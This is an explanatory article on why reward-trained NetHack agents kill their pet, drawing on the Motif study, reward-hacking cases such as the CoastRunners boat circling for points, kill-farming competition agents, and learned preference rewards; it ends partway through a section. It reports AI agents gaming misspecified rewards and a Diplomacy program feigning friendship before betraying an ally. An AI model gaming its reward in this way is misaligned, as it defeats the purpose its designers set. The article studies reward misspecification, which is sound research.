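# Game agents that harm their companions, and rewards learned from human-like judgements

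## What does a reader need to know about game agents, rewards and NetHack's pet?

In the computer game NetHack, a kitten or little dog usually accompanies the player from the first turn. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) reported that programs trained to maximise the game's score killed this pet in 99.4% of their games. Programs trained on a reward derived from a language model's judgements about events in the game killed it in 33.4%.

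The first group of programs learned to kill its companion and the second learned not to, though neither was given explicit instructions about it. Both learned from the numbers they received during training, so this section begins with what those numbers are and how a program learns from them.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, based on what the agent has observed so far. Training usually starts with a policy that acts more or less at random and adjusts it over millions or billions of steps, so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. An episode is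 one run from start to finish, which in NetHack means one game or the part of a game that a task allows.

Take an agent in a corridor. Gold worth 10 points lies three steps to the east, a coin worth 2 points lies one step to the west, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either. The observation is whatever the agent can see of the corridor, the actions are a step east and a step west, and the reward is the number of points gained at each step. To compare the two plans the agent needs a single figure for each, and that figure is the discounted return. Training looks for the policy that makes its expected value as large as possible:

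$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, π is the policy, and E is the average over all chance outcomes when the agent follows that policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. If the first move is step 0 and γ = 0.9, going east returns 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and going west returns 2, so the agent should go east. With γ = 0.4, the gold is worth only 1.6, so the agent should go west for the coin.

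If a sleeping cat lies in the corridor, the agent can step on it or take one extra move to go around it. Going around delays the gold by a step and lowers the return from 8.1 to 7.29, so an agent that learns this task well will step on the cat. The agent observes the cat, but the reward does not depend on what happens to it, and nothing else in the training protects it. A designer who wants the cat left alone has to include it in the reward or restrict the agent in some other way.

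The reward in this example is extrinsic, meaning that the environment supplies it. In NetHack, the increase in the game's score is an extrinsic reward, and a score-trained agent learns only from that reward. An intrinsic reward is an extra number from outside the game. Researchers first added intrinsic rewards mainly to make agents explore, because an agent that very rarely finds a reward has very little to learn from.

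Random Network Distillation, a common intrinsic reward, measures how unfamiliar an observation is. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to predict the first one's output. The reward is the prediction error, which is larger for observations that the agent has rarely met. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) tested this reward on NetHack in *The NetHack Learning Environment*. On the task of finding the first staircase down, it raised the success rate of agents playing a monk from 77% to 91% but lowered that of agents playing a wizard from 80% to 67%. Agents that received only this intrinsic reward made no significant progress through the dungeon.

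The intrinsic reward in Motif measures something else: how favourably a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, would judge the event that has just occurred. An agent can receive it alone or together with the game's own reward. In the second case Klissarov and colleagues add the two with a weight on each:

$$r_{\text{effective}} = \alpha_1 r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2 r_{\text{ext}}$$

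Setting α₂ to zero removes the game's reward altogether.

### When the reward misses the purpose

Reward hacking means obtaining a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The best-known example from a game comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat race in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to their reappearance. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

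DeepMind (2020) later used the same boat to explain a general hazard of "shaping" rewards. Designers often add these rewards for steps along the way, since an agent learns faster from frequent small rewards than from one at the end. They can change which policy is best, unless they take a "potential-based" form, in which a loop back to the same place earns no net reward. The rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners did not have that form, so the agent could earn more by circling than by racing.

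Careful reward design has limits. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if raising the expected return on one can never lower it on the other. It proves that a pair can be unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions by chance) only if one of the rewards is constant, which gives an agent nothing to learn from. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the set of policies is small enough.

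Killing the pet is a less clear case of reward hacking than the boat, which was meant to finish the race and never does. An agent that kills its pet may still raise its score as the task demands, but it violates an expectation that no one wrote into the task. The score is itself a stand-in for good play, though. Küttler and colleagues recommend it as a sensible measure of progress, but they note that expert players can win NetHack while keeping their score as low as possible, and they doubt that maximising the score is enough to produce an agent that wins.

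### NetHack and its pet

NetHack dates from 1987 and people still play it. The player controls a hero who must go down through more than 50 dungeon levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor, climb out again and pass five very hard final levels. The game is turn-based, so nothing moves until the player acts. The standard display is made of typed characters, with @ for the hero, d for a little dog, f for a kitten, and dashes and bars for walls. The game builds a new dungeon each time, so neither a person nor a program can win by memorising a route. There are about 580 types of monster and 450 types of item, and many of them interact in ways that take players years to learn.

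Death in NetHack is permanent, so when the hero dies, the player starts again on the first level with a new character. Avoidable deaths are so common that players have an acronym for them, YASD ("Yet Another Stupid Death"). A successful game lasts tens of thousands of turns or more, but most games end long before that.

The top line of the screen shows short text messages. According to the game's official guidebook, *A Guide to the Mazes of Menace* by Raymond and Stephenson (2023), these messages describe things the map cannot show. The guidebook's sample screen has the message "The bat bites!" Klissarov and colleagues found a message on roughly 10% to 20% of screens. They treat each message as a caption that briefly describes an event, such as "You kill the newt!", and their language model judges these captions.

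The hero's starting pet depends on the role the player picks. According to NetHackWiki's player-maintained page *Pet*, wizards start with a kitten, samurai with a little dog and knights with a saddled pony, while most other roles get a kitten or a little dog with equal probability. The pet moves by itself and tends to stay near the hero. It attacks hostile monsters and grows stronger by winning fights. A player can train it to bring objects by feeding it treats after it drops something. It also avoids stepping on cursed items, so a player can watch it to learn what not to pick up, and it can carry goods out of a shop without angering the shopkeeper.

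Pets can also hinder the hero by eating corpses the hero may need for food, blocking shots and spells, and waking monsters better left asleep. A starting pet is weak enough to die fighting a jackal or even a newt, so a dead pet doesn't necessarily mean the hero killed it. The pet-kill rate counts only episodes in which the agent itself kills the pet.

A player who no longer wants the pet can leave it behind without any special penalty. The pet follows the hero to another level only if it is on a leash or standing next to the hero when the hero leaves. Killing it lowers the hero's alignment record (a tally of conduct) by 15 points and Luck by one point, both of which are separate from the score.

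Harming the pet by accident is hard. When the hero walks onto its square, the two normally swap places, with a six in seven chance according to NetHackWiki. A failed swap only frightens the animal. To strike it, the player has to give a different command, such as a kick or the prefix that forces a fight. The game also displays a confirmation prompt before the attack. Klissarov and colleagues list one that reads "Really attack the little dog? [yn] (n)", where the final n marks "no" as the default.

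The confirmation question gives a person a chance to reconsider, but an agent in training receives it as one more observation and responds with one more keypress. The y key that means "yes" is also the key for a step to the north-west, so a policy that still acts at random will sometimes kick towards the pet and then happen to confirm. Confirming therefore does not show that an agent weighed the act as a person might. However, a policy that kills the pet in nearly every game has to produce the whole sequence reliably, which makes mere clumsiness a poor explanation.

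### The NetHack Learning Environment

Researchers train agents on NetHack through the NetHack Learning Environment, which Küttler and colleagues released in 2020. It keeps the game's rules and adds an interface for programs. At each step the agent receives the visible map as a grid of 21 by 79 symbols, a list of figures such as health and hunger, the current message and the hero's inventory. The agent then chooses one of 93 actions, which correspond to the keys a human player could press. For their first experiments, Küttler and colleagues cut the list to moving, searching, kicking and eating, which still left the agent a way to hit the pet.

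The environment's main attraction is its speed. On a laptop it ran about 14,000 steps a second, against about 60 for a comparable interface to Minecraft, which makes training runs of a billion steps practical. The agents still played poorly by human standards. The monk, the best of four characters in the first experiments, reached an average score of 748 and an average depth of between five and six levels, while people who win the game score at least in the low hundreds of thousands.

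The environment came with seven tasks. They share the same game and differ in what earns reward:

- In the staircase task the agent receives 100 for reaching the stairs down to the next level.
- The pet task gives the same 100, but only if the pet is next to the agent when it arrives.
- In the eating task the reward is the increase in the hero's nutrition.
- The gold task rewards the agent with the amount of gold it collects.
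- In the scouting task each newly uncovered square of the dungeon is worth 1.
- The score task uses the increase in the game's score from one step to the next, which early in the game comes mostly from killing monsters and going deeper.
- The oracle task gives 1,000 for reaching the Oracle, a character who sits somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels.

All seven tasks also subtract 0.001 for an action that takes no game time, such as walking into a wall. A later task, NetHackChallenge-v0, covers the full game. AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, says it was made especially for a NetHack competition.

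The environment is still in use. Its download page, PyPI's *NetHack Learning Environment (NLE)*, lists an April 2026 release that runs NetHack 3.6.7, one small revision after the 2020 version. Results from the environment therefore concern the 3.6 rules, although the NetHack DevTeam (2026), the volunteers who develop the game, released NetHack 5.0.0 in May 2026.

The pet task helps interpret the 99.4% because it shows what agents do when the animal's survival affects their reward. In the experiments of Küttler and colleagues, agents playing a monk completed it in 62% of episodes, against 77% for the plain staircase task. For the tourist, a much weaker character, the figures were 26% and 50%. The researchers attributed the gap to pets that die or fall through a trap door on the way. These episodes were short and seldom left the first level, so they provide little evidence about keeping a pet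 alive through a long game. But they show that fairly simple agents could bring the animal along when the reward depended on it. Klissarov and colleagues instead used the score task, the oracle task and three versions of the staircase task, none of which rewards agents for keeping a pet alive.

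## Why does an agent that maximises the score kill its pet?

Klissarov and colleagues offer two reasons for the 99.4% pet-kill rate. Killing the pet earns the agent points, and a dead pet can no longer kill monsters that the agent could have killed for points itself. They report no experiment that separates the two. NetHack's scoring rules are public, so anyone can work out how many points the kill earns and what the player loses by it.

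### The points for killing a kitten

For each kill, NetHack calculates how many experience points it is worth (the same points that decide when the hero gains a level) and adds four times that number to the score. Christman explains in *Experience value of monsters* that the experience value can't be looked up directly in the game's source files, because a function calculates it when the monster dies.

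The formula, which NetHackWiki's *Experience points* sets out in full, depends on the monster's level, speed, armour and attacks. For an animal with weak armour and no attack except an ordinary bite, most of the terms drop out:

$$\text{score for the kill} = 4 \times (1 + L^2 + s)$$

L is the animal's level. The speed bonus s is 0 for a speed of 12 or less, 3 for a speed from 13 to 18, and 5 for anything faster. A kitten starts at level 0 with a speed of 18, so killing it earns 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 experience points and 16 points of score. A newt, one of the weakest monsters in the game, is also level 0 but has a speed of 6, so killing it earns 1 experience point and 4 points of score.

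The experience points for killing an animal depend on its level when it dies, and pets gain levels by winning fights. Killing a level 3 pet with the same speed gives 1 + 9 + 3 = 13 experience points, or 52 points of score.

The other large source of early points is depth. According to NetHackWiki, the player receives 50 points at the end of the game for each dungeon level below the first, and one point for each gold piece beyond the hero's starting money. But Klissarov and colleagues describe their score-trained agent as guided by rewards for changing level and picking up gold, so the running score that the environment reads must already include these points.

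| Event | Experience points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent kills a newt | 1 | 4 |
| The agent kills a kitten at level 0 | 4 | 16 |
| The agent kills its pet at level 3 | 13 | 52 |
| The agent reaches a new dungeon level | 0 | 50 |
| The pet kills a newt | 0 | 0 |

A starting kitten is therefore worth four newts, or about a third of a staircase.

These figures assume that the scoring rules stayed the same between versions. Küttler and colleagues built the environment on NetHack 3.6.6, but the line of code that multiplies experience by four comes from NetHackWiki's listing of an older version, *Source:NetHack 3.4.3/src/exper.c*. Arch Linux's copy of the game's manual has the same multiplier in its rough estimate of the score, which is the gold found plus four times the experience.

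### Why so small a reward is enough

A kitten would be worth only 16 points, about 2% of the 748 that Küttler and colleagues' score-trained monks averaged. It may seem odd that an agent would learn so reliably to collect such a small reward.

The kitten is an attractive target because it is easy to reach. The agent has to find a newt or a staircase first, and a staircase may lie behind a locked or hidden door. The kitten is there on the first turn of nearly every game and tends to stay close. The points also arrive as soon as the agent kills it, so the learning algorithm can easily connect them to the action that earned them. An agent that plays millions of games has this opportunity in almost all of them, and nothing in the score discourages it from killing the kitten.

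Still, the incentive doesn't guarantee that an agent will kill its pet. Küttler and colleagues also trained tourists on the score, and these averaged only 11 points. If killing the starting pet brings at least 16 points, those agents can have done it in at most about 70% of their games, and the limit is lower still because some of their points came from depth. The tourist is a weak character, and its agents learned very little. The near-universal killing that Klissarov and colleagues found therefore occurred in agents competent enough to act on the incentive.

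The game's code also supports the second reason. In NetHackWiki's *Source:NetHack 3.6.1/src/mon.c*, one routine handles monsters that the player kills and another handles monsters that other monsters kill. Only the first awards experience. When the kitten kills a newt, the agent keeps the points it already had but misses the 4 it would have earned by killing the newt itself. After four such newts, it has missed as many points as it would gain by killing the kitten.

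This reason is weaker than the first, because a living pet can also raise the score. It fights monsters that might otherwise kill the hero, and a hero who lives longer has more time to earn points. Which effect is larger depends on how well the agent fights without help, but killing the pet earns 16 points either way.

### What the killing costs, and why the agent barely notices

NetHack punishes the player for killing a pet, but not through the score. The 3.6.1 listing confirms the two penalties, 15 points off the hero's alignment record and one point of Luck, and neither changes the score. The routine first prints a message, which for a kitten reads "You kill the poor kitten!" It then lowers Luck, awards the same experience as it would for a hostile monster, and lowers the alignment record. It ends with a rumble of distant thunder, which is explained in a code comment as the god's displeasure.

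NetHackWiki reports that a player who wins or escapes from the dungeon with a living pet alongside receives extra points equal to the pet's remaining health. A starting kitten would add only a few points, and the agents in these experiments came nowhere near winning.

The penalties could still lower the score indirectly. Luck affects many chance events, and NetHackWiki's *Luck* lists hitting a monster and finding a hidden door among them. Most seriously, a hero close to death can pray for rescue, but if Luck is below zero, the prayer angers the god instead. The game restores one point of lost Luck on every 600th turn of the game, so a hero who kills the pet on turn 50 has bad Luck until turn 600, unless something else changes it. The alignment record stays low until later conduct makes up for it.

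How much a later loss counts against killing the pet depends on the discount factor. As an invented example, suppose the agent kills its kitten on turn 50, prays on turn 550, and dies because the prayer fails. A successful prayer would have let it earn another 200 points, and each step takes one turn. Küttler and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 for the game's reward in their experiments with Random Network Distillation. At that rate, a reward 500 steps away keeps 0.999^500, or about 61%, of its value, so the loss counts as about 121 points when the agent kills the kitten. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss counts as about 1.3 points, far less than the 16 points for killing the kitten.

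With a factor of 0.99, discounting alone makes the loss smaller than the gain. With 0.999, the loss is larger if the agent would survive long enough to need that prayer in more than about 13% of games (16 divided by 121). This may happen in few games. The score-trained agents of Küttler and colleagues lasted between 615 and 932 turns on average, depending on the character, and many of their deaths had nothing to do with prayer. The algorithm would also have to detect the connection between a kick on turn 50 and a death on turn 550, with hundreds of other actions in between and a different dungeon in every game.

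The shortened list of actions in the first experiments had no command for prayer, so a failed prayer could not harm those agents. Klissarov and colleagues also restricted the actions for the score task, leaving out the commands for using armour and weapons. NetHack's designers set the penalty for killing a pet with players in mind who can use the whole game and hope to survive for tens of thousands of turns. It has much less effect on an agent that has few commands and survives only briefly.

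### The same kitten in the pet task

In the environment's pet task, killing the same animal brings no reward and throws away the 100 for reaching the stairs with it.

Monks trained on this task succeeded in 62% of episodes, and their episodes lasted 297 turns on average. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward of 100 received after 297 turns is worth about 74 at the start. Multiplying that by the success rate gives a living kitten a value of about 46 on the first turn. By comparison, killing the kitten in the score task earns 16 points.

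Agents in the pet task also improved when they explored more. Adding an exploration bonus, Random Network Distillation, raised the monk's success rate from 62% to 74%, the valkyrie's from 63% to 82% and the tourist's from 26% to 49%. With the bonus, the valkyrie brought her pet to the stairs more often than she reached them alone without the bonus in the plain staircase task (75%).

The reward in the pet task depends on whether the pet is alive and next to the agent at the stairs, where the episode ends. An agent could let the pet go hungry or come close to death on the way without losing any reward, so the task doesn't teach it any general regard for the animal. The pet task produced the behaviour it rewarded, which was having the pet present at the end, just as the score task produced the behaviour that earns points.

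### A high score is not the same as good play

The score doesn't measure good play accurately, so a high score is not a reason to accept the dead kitten as part of playing well. The game's manual distinguishes winning from "merely playing to beat other people's high scores", and experienced players have shown that the two can differ greatly.

NetHackWiki describes winning with the lowest possible score as one of the more difficult challenges in the game, and says that low-scoring wins generally carry more prestige. It recommends playing as a pacifist, identifying items only in ways that earn no points, dropping all gold before the final offering, and making sure that no pet is nearby at the end, because the pet's health would add to the score. In NetHack 3.6, the minimum score for a win is 12,200 points when the lowest level of the dungeon is at depth 45. All of these points come from depth,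 with 2,200 for descending (44 × 50) and 10,000 for going far below level 20, so a player can win without earning any points from killing.

At the other extreme, a tournament player won with 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 points, the largest number the score counter could hold. NetHackWiki attributes scores of this size to a bug that let players duplicate gold without limit. People, like programs, can evidently exploit the score, though these players knew that doing so was not the same as playing well.

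Trained agents show a milder version of the same gap. Küttler and colleagues trained monks on the scouting task, which rewards newly uncovered squares, and these reached an average depth of 5.3 levels with a score of 372. Monks trained on the score reached almost the same depth, 5.4, with twice the score. Depth accounts for about 220 points in both cases, so nearly all of the difference must come from fighting and collecting. Küttler and colleagues point out that avoiding fights lowers the risk of an early death. It also means facing easier opponents, because the hero gains levels more slowly and the game creates stronger monsters as the hero's level rises. Human players sometimes delay levelling up for this reason, but an agent that does so gives up points.

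The rules also let a player build up points without going deeper into the dungeon. Killing thirteen newts earns slightly more than reaching a new dungeon level, and the thirteenth newt is worth as much as the first. The game reduces the experience only for monsters that have come back from the dead or split off from another monster. It halves the amount from the 21st kill of a kind, and after 240 kills it gives one sixty-fourth. This reduction affects pudding farming, in which a player divides a black pudding again and again and kills the copies. BotHack, a program with hand-written rules, relied on this technique to grow strong before the NetHack DevTeam removed it. Ordinary weak monsters remain worth their full amount, so an agent that keeps killing them could collect a respectable score on the early levels.

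The score-trained agent of Klissarov and colleagues descended greedily, attracted by the points for new levels and the gold lying there, and met dangerous monsters before it was strong enough to fight them. Agents trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and survived longer. They also finished with a higher score, although their reward did not include the score. The score-trained agent had therefore learned to take points that were close and easy to get instead of finding the best way to score. In almost every game, the first easy points available were for killing the pet standing next to it.

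## Do human players avoid such acts, and what does "unintuitive" mean?

Klissarov and colleagues describe killing the pet as "not intuitive for most humans" and think most people would do it only if the game forced them to. They interpret the lower pet-kill rate of Motif's agents as a sign that the learned reward had picked up this intuition, but they did not measure how often people kill their pets. Research on other games gives the claim some support, but how much depends on what "intuitive" means.

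### Four meanings of the word

Someone who calls killing the kitten unintuitive may mean that it is morally wrong. No animal suffers when the letter f disappears from the screen, so the wrong must be in the story, where the hero betrays a companion, or in what the act expresses about the player. NetHack's designers seem to have seen it this way too, since the game describes the victim as "poor" and lowers the hero's record of conduct.

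"Unintuitive" may also mean that killing the pet is a bad move. It usually is for a player who wants to win, because the player loses a useful helper and gains only a few points, which don't help in getting the Amulet. The same act may be a good move for an agent that learns only from the score and dies within a thousand turns.

An act can also go against how the designers meant people to play. The rules allow the hero to kill the pet, but the confirmation question discourages it. This objection doesn't always coincide with the other two. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes agents in a 2021 NetHack competition that stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. This earned a high score, and few players would call it cruel, but the agents ignored the game's main quest.

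Finally, "unintuitive" can mean unfamiliar, but that meaning doesn't fit killing the pet well. Players know that they can kill it, and the game has a question, a message and a penalty for doing so. The act itself would hardly surprise them, though they might be surprised that an agent does it in nearly every game.

A human player who hopes to win has moral, strategic and game-design reasons not to kill the pet. This makes the lower pet-kill rate hard to interpret, because a language model that ranked events only by how much they help the player win would also give "You kill the poor kitten!" a low rank, without any moral judgement. Separating the three reasons would require testing acts where they conflict, such as a cruel act that helps the hero win.

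### How people treat characters in games

Weaver and Lewis (2012), in *Mirrored morality*, had 75 people fill in a questionnaire about their moral values and then play the first full act of Fallout 3, a post-apocalyptic role-playing game. The researchers recorded the sessions and classified the players' moral decisions. Most players made moral choices and treated the characters much as they would treat real people. Their questionnaire answers also predicted some of the differences between players.

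Players who behaved antisocially felt more guilt but enjoyed the game no less. Guilt therefore doesn't seem to deter players much in such games, at least those who mainly want to have fun.

*How Do Video Games Elicit Guilt in Players?* (Ahn, Grizzard and Lee, 2021) reports another experiment, on where the guilt comes from. In a seven-minute chapter of the crime game Heavy Rain, 101 students controlled the same man as he questioned a murder victim's mother, who ends up in tears. About half had first read that he was a detective working for a victim's family, and the others that he was the killer in disguise. Players felt guiltier the worse they thought the man was, and the more they regarded his actions as their own. The researchers call the results tentative, partly because they revised their statistical model during peer review.

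If the second finding also holds in NetHack, the confirmation question should make killing the pet feel worse, because a player who has just answered "yes" to "Really attack the little dog?" can't easily blame the game. The finding would also explain why Klissarov and colleagues make an exception for players whom the game forces to kill, since people feel less guilt for what they had to do.

Ahn and colleagues also cite earlier work by Lin, in which players felt more guilt after attacking characters presented as human than after attacking dehumanised ones. *It's Double Edged* (Hodge, Taylor and McAlaney, 2019), a questionnaire study of adolescents' moral reasoning and video game play, describes earlier research on players from a Mass Effect forum. Of the moral values that earlier research measured, only concern about care and harm predicted the players' moral decisions.

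People may behave differently when their own character is in danger. *Surviving at Any Cost* (Cristofari and Guitton, 2014) studied guilt that players volunteered in a multiplayer online zombie game. Acts that immediately harmed others came mostly from panic, and players regretted them more often than other questionable acts. Guilt also predicted later attempts to make amends. The paper concludes that extreme conditions weaken the influence of ethical norms on decisions. NetHack players face similar pressure, but a kitten poses no threat on the first turn, and the other survivors in the zombie game were real people.

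The claim about the pet depends on attachment to an animal companion, which none of this work measures. The kitten has no face and no dialogue, so it may arouse less sympathy than a crying mother. But it stays near the hero and fights the hero's enemies, unlike a stranger in Fallout 3.

### Players who treat harm as play

Some players in the Fallout 3 study behaved immorally. Weaver told Popular Science (*Want to Dominate The Game?*, 2012) that these were the experienced players, who knew this game or similar ones and chose whatever made their character stronger, even if others died as a result. Hodge and colleagues cite a related finding from earlier research on violent games, that players who knew the game better felt less guilt and enjoyed it more.

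One explanation is moral disengagement, in which people can present a harmful act as justified, play down its consequences or their own part in it, or blame the victim. *Testing Moral Disengagement and Proteus Effect Predictions on Feelings of Guilt* applies this idea to games, where acts that a player would condemn in real life may become permissible or even desirable. Klimmt and colleagues give a related account, in which players manage their moral concerns to keep enjoying the game. Shafer objects that this account leaves out games that offer a choice between good and evil. NetHack offers such a choice, since the player can leave the kitten alone.

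Some players also cause harm out of curiosity. Popular Science attributes much of the violence in Grand Theft Auto to this, saying that players shoot pedestrians to see what happens and, after dying, carry on almost where they left off. In NetHack, death is permanent and bad Luck persists, so players have a practical reason to restrain their curiosity.

In-game rewards and penalties also make good behaviour harder to interpret. Fallout 3 tells players when they have gained or lost "Karma", which affects how friendly other characters are. The Conversation's *Videogames and morality* points out that an apparently kind act may therefore be an attempt to exploit this system. Similarly, a NetHack player who spares the kitten may just be avoiding the game's penalty for killing it.

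Based on these studies, most newcomers would probably hesitate to kill the pet. The evidence is weaker for veterans, who may feel little guilt and spare it mainly because it is useful. The studies don't measure how often either group actually kills the pet, so there is no human figure to compare with 99.4% or 33.4%.

### Counting pet killings in recorded games

The recordings needed to measure how often human players kill their pets already exist. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) released NLD-NAO, a collection of 1,511,228 games that 48,454 people played on a public server between 2009 and 2020. Nobody appears to have published a count of the pet killings in it.

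Each game also comes with a summary of 26 fields, such as the character's role, the score and the cause of death. The fields that Hambro and colleagues name do not cover the pet, so a researcher would have to search the recordings. These contain the text characters on the screen, their colours and the cursor position, but not the keys the player pressed. Messages appear on the screen, so a program could look for "You kill the poor kitten!" and its variants for other animals. It would also have to allow for named pets and for changes in wording, since the games span versions 3.4.0 to 3.6.6.

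Even with the keys missing, if the confirmation question appears just before the killing, the player almost certainly meant to attack. If no question appears, the pet may have died from a stray arrow or spell. The computing is also manageable, since Hambro and colleagues could run through the whole collection in about 15 hours on ten processors.

It would be fairer to compare humans and agents over only the opening turns, because longer games leave more time to kill a pet. The median human game lasted 3,766 turns, whereas the score-trained agents of Küttler and colleagues survived for fewer than a thousand on average. The human players at least weren't all experts, since their median score was 836, not far above the average of 748 for Küttler and colleagues' monks.

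The collection has about 31 games per player, so it could also show whether people kill their pets more often as they gain experience, as Weaver's explanation would suggest, but not why they do it. Hambro and colleagues note that people may play for fun or discovery, and a player who kills the kitten once out of curiosity looks the same on screen as one who wants the points.

### Surprising moves that experts came to admire

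Even if a count showed that people almost never kill their pets, it would be a mistake to punish an agent for everything that people almost never do. Dharna and colleagues collect several cases in which a program's play looked wrong to experts but turned out to be strong.

The best-known example is from 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, in a type of move that players learn to make only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who watched from the London office, says he and his colleagues spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. AlphaGo won, and Silver says the move is now part of Go knowledge.

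Libratus, a poker program that defeated top professionals in 2017, surprised people with the size of its bets. With 100 dollars in the pot, a person will usually bet between 25 and 100 dollars, or perhaps 150 when feeling adventurous, but Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. Its developer Noam Brown says that good players had long neglected such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players, who often bet everything for no reason. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

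The third case is from Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War. Meta's program Diplodocus played a version in which players can't talk to each other. In one game, it played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could no longer build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player, now worries less about defending his own home centres (where a power can build units) and heads for safer areas when under attack. He still won't fully copy the risky naval opening that Diplodocus used as Germany. He suspects it would improve his average result, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he could have done well in.

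A reward that punished whatever surprised people would have discouraged all three strategies. Killing the pet is different, mainly because of what the programs were trying to achieve. In Go, poker and Diplomacy, the program and its opponents share the same measure of success, so a strange move that keeps winning is not a bad move. NetHack's score is only a stand-in for good play. If killing the kitten raises the score, that shows the act earns points, but it doesn't resolve the other objections.

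A strategy can achieve a sound goal and still be unacceptable. Dharna and colleagues also describe an experimental fusion reactor in which a trained controller had to keep the plasma stable. It succeeded by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team retrained the controller without access to those coils. Killing the pet is more like this case than like move 37. The physicists knew exactly what the strategy achieved, and they rejected it because it damaged something that the reward left out.

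Diplomacy also provides an example of an act that is open to moral objection but not to strategic objection. In another game, Diplodocus repeatedly gave Zijlstra's units support that had no tactical use, which he read as an offer of friendship. Once he had left himself a little exposed, it launched a crippling attack. Such a betrayal would be wrong in ordinary life, but it is a normal part of Diplomacy.

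| Act | Wrong if taken as real? | Bad for winning? | Against the intended way of playing? | Unfamiliar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing the pet in NetHack | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Staying on early levels to collect points | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo's move 37 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Libratus's overbets | No | No | No | Among top players |
| Diplodocus abandoning England | No | No | No | Yes |
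| Diplodocus betraying its ally | Yes | No | No | No |

### What a judge of single events can tell

Motif's language model compares short captions without seeing the rest of the game. The caption "You kill the poor kitten!" is enough to judge the killing of a pet, because it names both the act and the victim, and later events are unlikely to make the act kind.

The surprising strategies are much harder to judge in this way. Someone reading a caption for move 37 would learn only that a stone had gone where players are taught not to put it. England's retreat would look like a defeat. The overbet is harder still, since a beginner's blunder and one of Libratus's best plays could have the same caption. According to Brown, overbetting works only in the right situations and with the right mix of strong and weak hands, so even an expert would need to see many hands to tell the two apart.

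Judging longer stretches of play would help in some of these cases. In 2023, Klissarov and colleagues considered it impractical to have a language model assess whole episodes of a long game, because it could process only a limited amount of text. Some models can process more, but a model that judges the whole game still needs a standard for what counts as playing well.

Even Motif's rankings of events involving pets don't consistently reflect how cruel the events are. Klissarov and colleagues list a kick at a kitten among the captions that the reward model rated lowest, but also the harmless "You swap places with your kitten". When they told the language model to prefer agents that engage in combat, "Really attack the little dog?" was among the captions that rose most in the ranking. A firm moral objection to hurting the pet should have kept that caption near the bottom, so its rank seems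 to have depended at least partly on whether the attack served the aim in the prompt.

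## How is a reward learned from a language model's judgements?

Motif works in three phases. A language model compares pairs of captions, a small neural network learns to score each caption in line with those comparisons, and an agent then trains with the scores as its reward. The method builds on earlier work in which people made the comparisons.

### Learning from people's comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the real reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the clip that better matched a short description of the task. They could also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare. The paper used comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

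People can't rate every step of a training run that lasts thousands of hours. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the contractors' choices, and used its output as the reward. People then had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did. With 5,500 comparisons, or about five hours of work, the agents made substantial progress in most of the seven Atari games. From 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

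A reward model learns very little from comparing clips of an agent's play if every clip shows the same aimless wandering. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that agents trained from comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that demand a lot of exploration. Agents did much better in both games when they started by imitating an expert.

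The year after Motif, *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to Bleeding Edge, a commercial team combat game from 2020. The agent learned to imitate 9,875 hours of human play and, like the human players, ran to any of three launch pads. It then learned to go consistently to the left pad, using a reward model trained on comparisons. The right pad was harder because the agent almost never reached it from half of the starting points, so it had few successes to learn from.

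After training on about 100 comparisons, the Bleeding Edge reward model predicted more than 90% of new ones correctly. However, these comparisons came from a simple rule that ranked the preferred pad above the others and faster runs above slower ones. Jelley and colleagues call this a limitation, since a real game designer would be less consistent.

In Motif, the judge is a language model. Chatbot developers had already begun to replace human judges with language models because human feedback is expensive. Klissarov and colleagues also argue that judging is often easier than acting. A language model can recognise that an open door is useful in NetHack without knowing which key opens a door.

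### Comparing the captions

The captions came from games played by score-trained agents. Klissarov and colleagues trained these agents in ten separate runs of a billion steps each, recording 100 games after every 100 million steps of each run. The resulting 10,000 or so games contain about 10 million screens and range from unskilled early play to the agents' best. The recordings include neither the agents' actions nor their rewards. Since score-trained agents learn to kill their pets, the captions probably include many pet deaths, but the paper gives no count.

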